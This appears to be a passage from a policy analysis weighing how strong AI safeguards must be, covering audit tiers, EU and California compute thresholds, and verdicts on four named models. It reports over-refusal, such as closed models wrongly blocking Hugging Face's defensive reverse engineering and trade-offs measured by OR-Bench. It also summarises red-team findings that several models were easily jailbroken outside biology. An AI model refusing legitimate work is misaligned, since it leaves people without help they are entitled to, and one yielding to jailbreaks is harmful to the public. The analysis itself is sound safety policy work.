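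GovAI sketches how to combine such results into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a product's protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. The scheme is preliminary because current tests mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier developer undergo a basic outside audit, equivalent to the best current practice, and that the companies closest to the state of the art soon move to a deeper one. In the deeper audit, outsiders would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The same structure would suit safeguards, with cheap defences for every frontier model and more expensive ones as uplift grows.

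### The case against stronger requirements

Much of the cost of a safeguard is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. A filtering team that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $5 billion. Timm and colleagues call their recommended defences low-cost, but they also say the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. A new company can copy the published methods, but it still has to find and fix the weaknesses in its own version.

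Safeguards also block people who are trying to prevent harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack, according to CBS News, so it turned to open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The letter is a good argument against banning open models, but it doesn't show that developers should release them without careful testing.

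The trade-off between blocking attackers and helping researchers can vary. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a test of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But they also note that Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards with almost no drop in answers to harmless prompts.

Model size may affect this trade-off. While developing Beam, Reflection trained a separate model to behave safely, and Beam then learned from it. When Reflection enlarged that model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, using the same data and method, its mistaken refusals fell by almost half, while its success at handling harmful requests fell by about 3%. If this holds for other developers, those with small models will have to refuse more legitimate work to get the same protection.

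A third objection is that the effort would do more good elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists priorities that include using AI to detect outbreaks and screening people who request access to biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum also considers society-wide measures an important complement to safeguards on models. Detecting an outbreak earlier would help no matter which model an attacker had used, even one whose weights had been released and could not be withdrawn. However, a developer that saves $2 million on filters is unlikely to spend the money on detecting outbreaks, so the objection is more useful to a government dividing a budget than to a company defending weak safeguards.

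### How the law handles proportionality

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as its main test for which models need the most attention. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations count as posing systemic risk, and their developers must make sure that they are safe and secure. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

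The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the developer. Signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced measure can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A developer with weak safeguards would struggle to meet that standard by arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated harm.

The code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of such a model need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a further exemption from independent outside evaluation. To qualify, the developer must demonstrate, partly through comparable benchmark results, that its model is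 similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the code.

On that description, the exemption is very different from a marginal-risk argument, which a developer can make by comparing its model with an unprotected rival. To claim the exemption, the developer needs a reference model that complies. The exemption also reduces the developer's evaluation and publication duties, but not the protection its model needs.

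California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be.

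Complying with such laws doesn't make a developer's safeguards adequate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the European code and SB 53, but METR states that it doesn't believe the resulting policy reduces risk to acceptable levels.

Computation is easy to measure but an unreliable guide to danger. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, hundreds of models may pass the European computation threshold within a few years, so it would no longer single out the most advanced ones. The site suggests also considering capability and giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk.

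A computation limit can also miss a capable model. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a third of the European limit and a thirtieth of California's. Beam's later training included four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips and may have taken the total over the European limit, so the calculation doesn't settle Beam's legal status. But it shows that an efficient model can be very knowledgeable about biology after relatively little pretraining.

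California's revenue limit protects small companies from paperwork regardless of what their models can do. A small developer with a dangerous model therefore has fewer duties than a large developer with a safer one when both models exceed the computation limit.

### Four cases

These verdicts rest on public evidence, most of it from 2026.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Beam | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
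|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below an outside threshold? | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Small marginal uplift shown? | Partly | Yes in biology, less clearly elsewhere | No | No |
| Main cost of stronger safeguards | Refused legitimate work | Less useful biological knowledge | Staff and filters | Extending existing filters |
| Can protection be added later? | Yes | No | Yes, if only hosted | Yes |
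| Stronger as models improve? | Yes | No record yet | No sign of it | Yes in biology |
| Verdict on lighter safeguards | Proportionate | Narrowly defensible | Not justified by public evidence | Not proportionate outside biology |
| Confidence | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | Fairly high |

#### Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under the less strict of its two sets of protections. It said its tests had found only limited risk of the model helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that risk against its own threshold, and outsiders can't easily confirm the judgment because the model has the same general capability score as Claude Opus 4, which received the stricter protections.

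The rest of the evidence favours Anthropic. The company hosts the model and can add filters at any time, and it gives its more capable models stronger protection. Stricter safeguards would also have a drawback, since Anthropic's most heavily protected models refuse many more harmless questions than most other models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 probably provides little marginal uplift today, because the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 score eight to nine points higher on Epoch AI's index and refuse fewer dangerous questions. Both came out after Haiku 4.5, so they are a stronger reason to keep its lighter safeguards than to have chosen them originally. The lighter safeguards seem proportionate, but that verdict would be much weaker if Haiku 4.5 scored close to Claude Opus 4 on VCT with refusals removed from both.

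#### Beam

Beam probably meets other companies' thresholds. It scored 52% on the text questions in VCT, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" when it scored about 41% on a different set of VCT questions. Reflection argues that Beam adds almost nothing to what people can already download. Its evidence for this is good in biology, more limited in chemistry and less reassuring in cyber.

Reflection also trained Beam to refuse more than most open-weight models do. In the company's own run of BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions, the second-highest share among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. These figures aren't comparable with Marshall and colleagues' results, because Reflection used different graders. GPT-oss 120B, for example, scored 61.3% in Reflection's run and 47.1% in theirs.

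Filtering the training data would have been a more durable safeguard than these refusals. Reflection describes removing personal information and sexual content, and says future filtering will target individual harms. This suggests it didn't filter Beam's data specifically for dangerous biology. Such filtering might have made the model less useful to scientists.

The release is narrowly defensible because attackers already had open-weight models that were as good or better on most of the biological tests. Confidence in this judgment is low to moderate because the release is irreversible and the human trial was too small to reveal much. The judgment doesn't apply to Reflection's next model. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and those results would be a better basis for a decision.

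#### Mistral Medium 3.5

Of the four, Mistral has the best case for lighter safeguards based on general capability. Mistral Medium 3.5 came out in 2026 but scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. It is therefore below the frontier as Brundage and colleagues define it. But its score is also close to Claude Opus 4's, so trailing the leading models doesn't establish that it is safe.

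Epoch AI's 2025 review found no public record of biological risk tests at Mistral. The company's safeguards also don't seem to be getting stronger. Marshall and colleagues found that Mistral Medium 3.1, Medium 3.5 and Large 3 all refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of the dangerous questions.

The harm from Mistral Medium 3.5 is probably small, because GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scores more than nine points higher. But Mistral could probably refuse a much larger share of dangerous questions with little effect on legitimate users, as Google did, although Google has more money and already had filters to build on. The public evidence therefore doesn't justify Mistral's very light safeguards. A published VCT result showing that the model is weak in virology could reverse this conclusion. If Mistral has released the weights, the lack of evidence is more serious.

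#### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5

Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, although Marshall and colleagues note that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had already reached an alert threshold in the same area. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher general score than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers treated as over their own thresholds, so Gemini 3.1 Pro probably wouldn't fall below a threshold set by an outside body.

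Gemini 3.1 Pro's light protection outside biology was not proportionate in July 2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology, where Google has strengthened its safeguards, but the model was easy to break in every other domain. Google may reasonably give priority to biology because a pandemic could kill more people than a chemical attack. However, it already runs filters on this model, so extending them to chemistry and cyber should take much less work than building them from nothing.

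The chemical results have some weaknesses. Timm and colleagues report that their experts disagreed more about whether the chemical and explosives requests were clearly harmful. The automated graders also wrongly counted 7.6% of failed chemical attacks as successes, the highest rate of any domain. Errors at that rate can't plausibly explain the result, because each universal jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of a domain's requests. A larger uncertainty is whether Google has extended its filters since the test.

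The same verdict applies more strongly to Grok 4.5, which was cheaper to break and yielded more universal jailbreaks. xAI has also explained less about its safeguards. In a review of earlier models, ailabwatch noted that the company claimed to have filters against chemical and biological weapons abuse but didn't describe them. Later versions of Grok have done better in other companies' tests, so this judgment applies only to Grok 4.5 as FAR.AI tested it.
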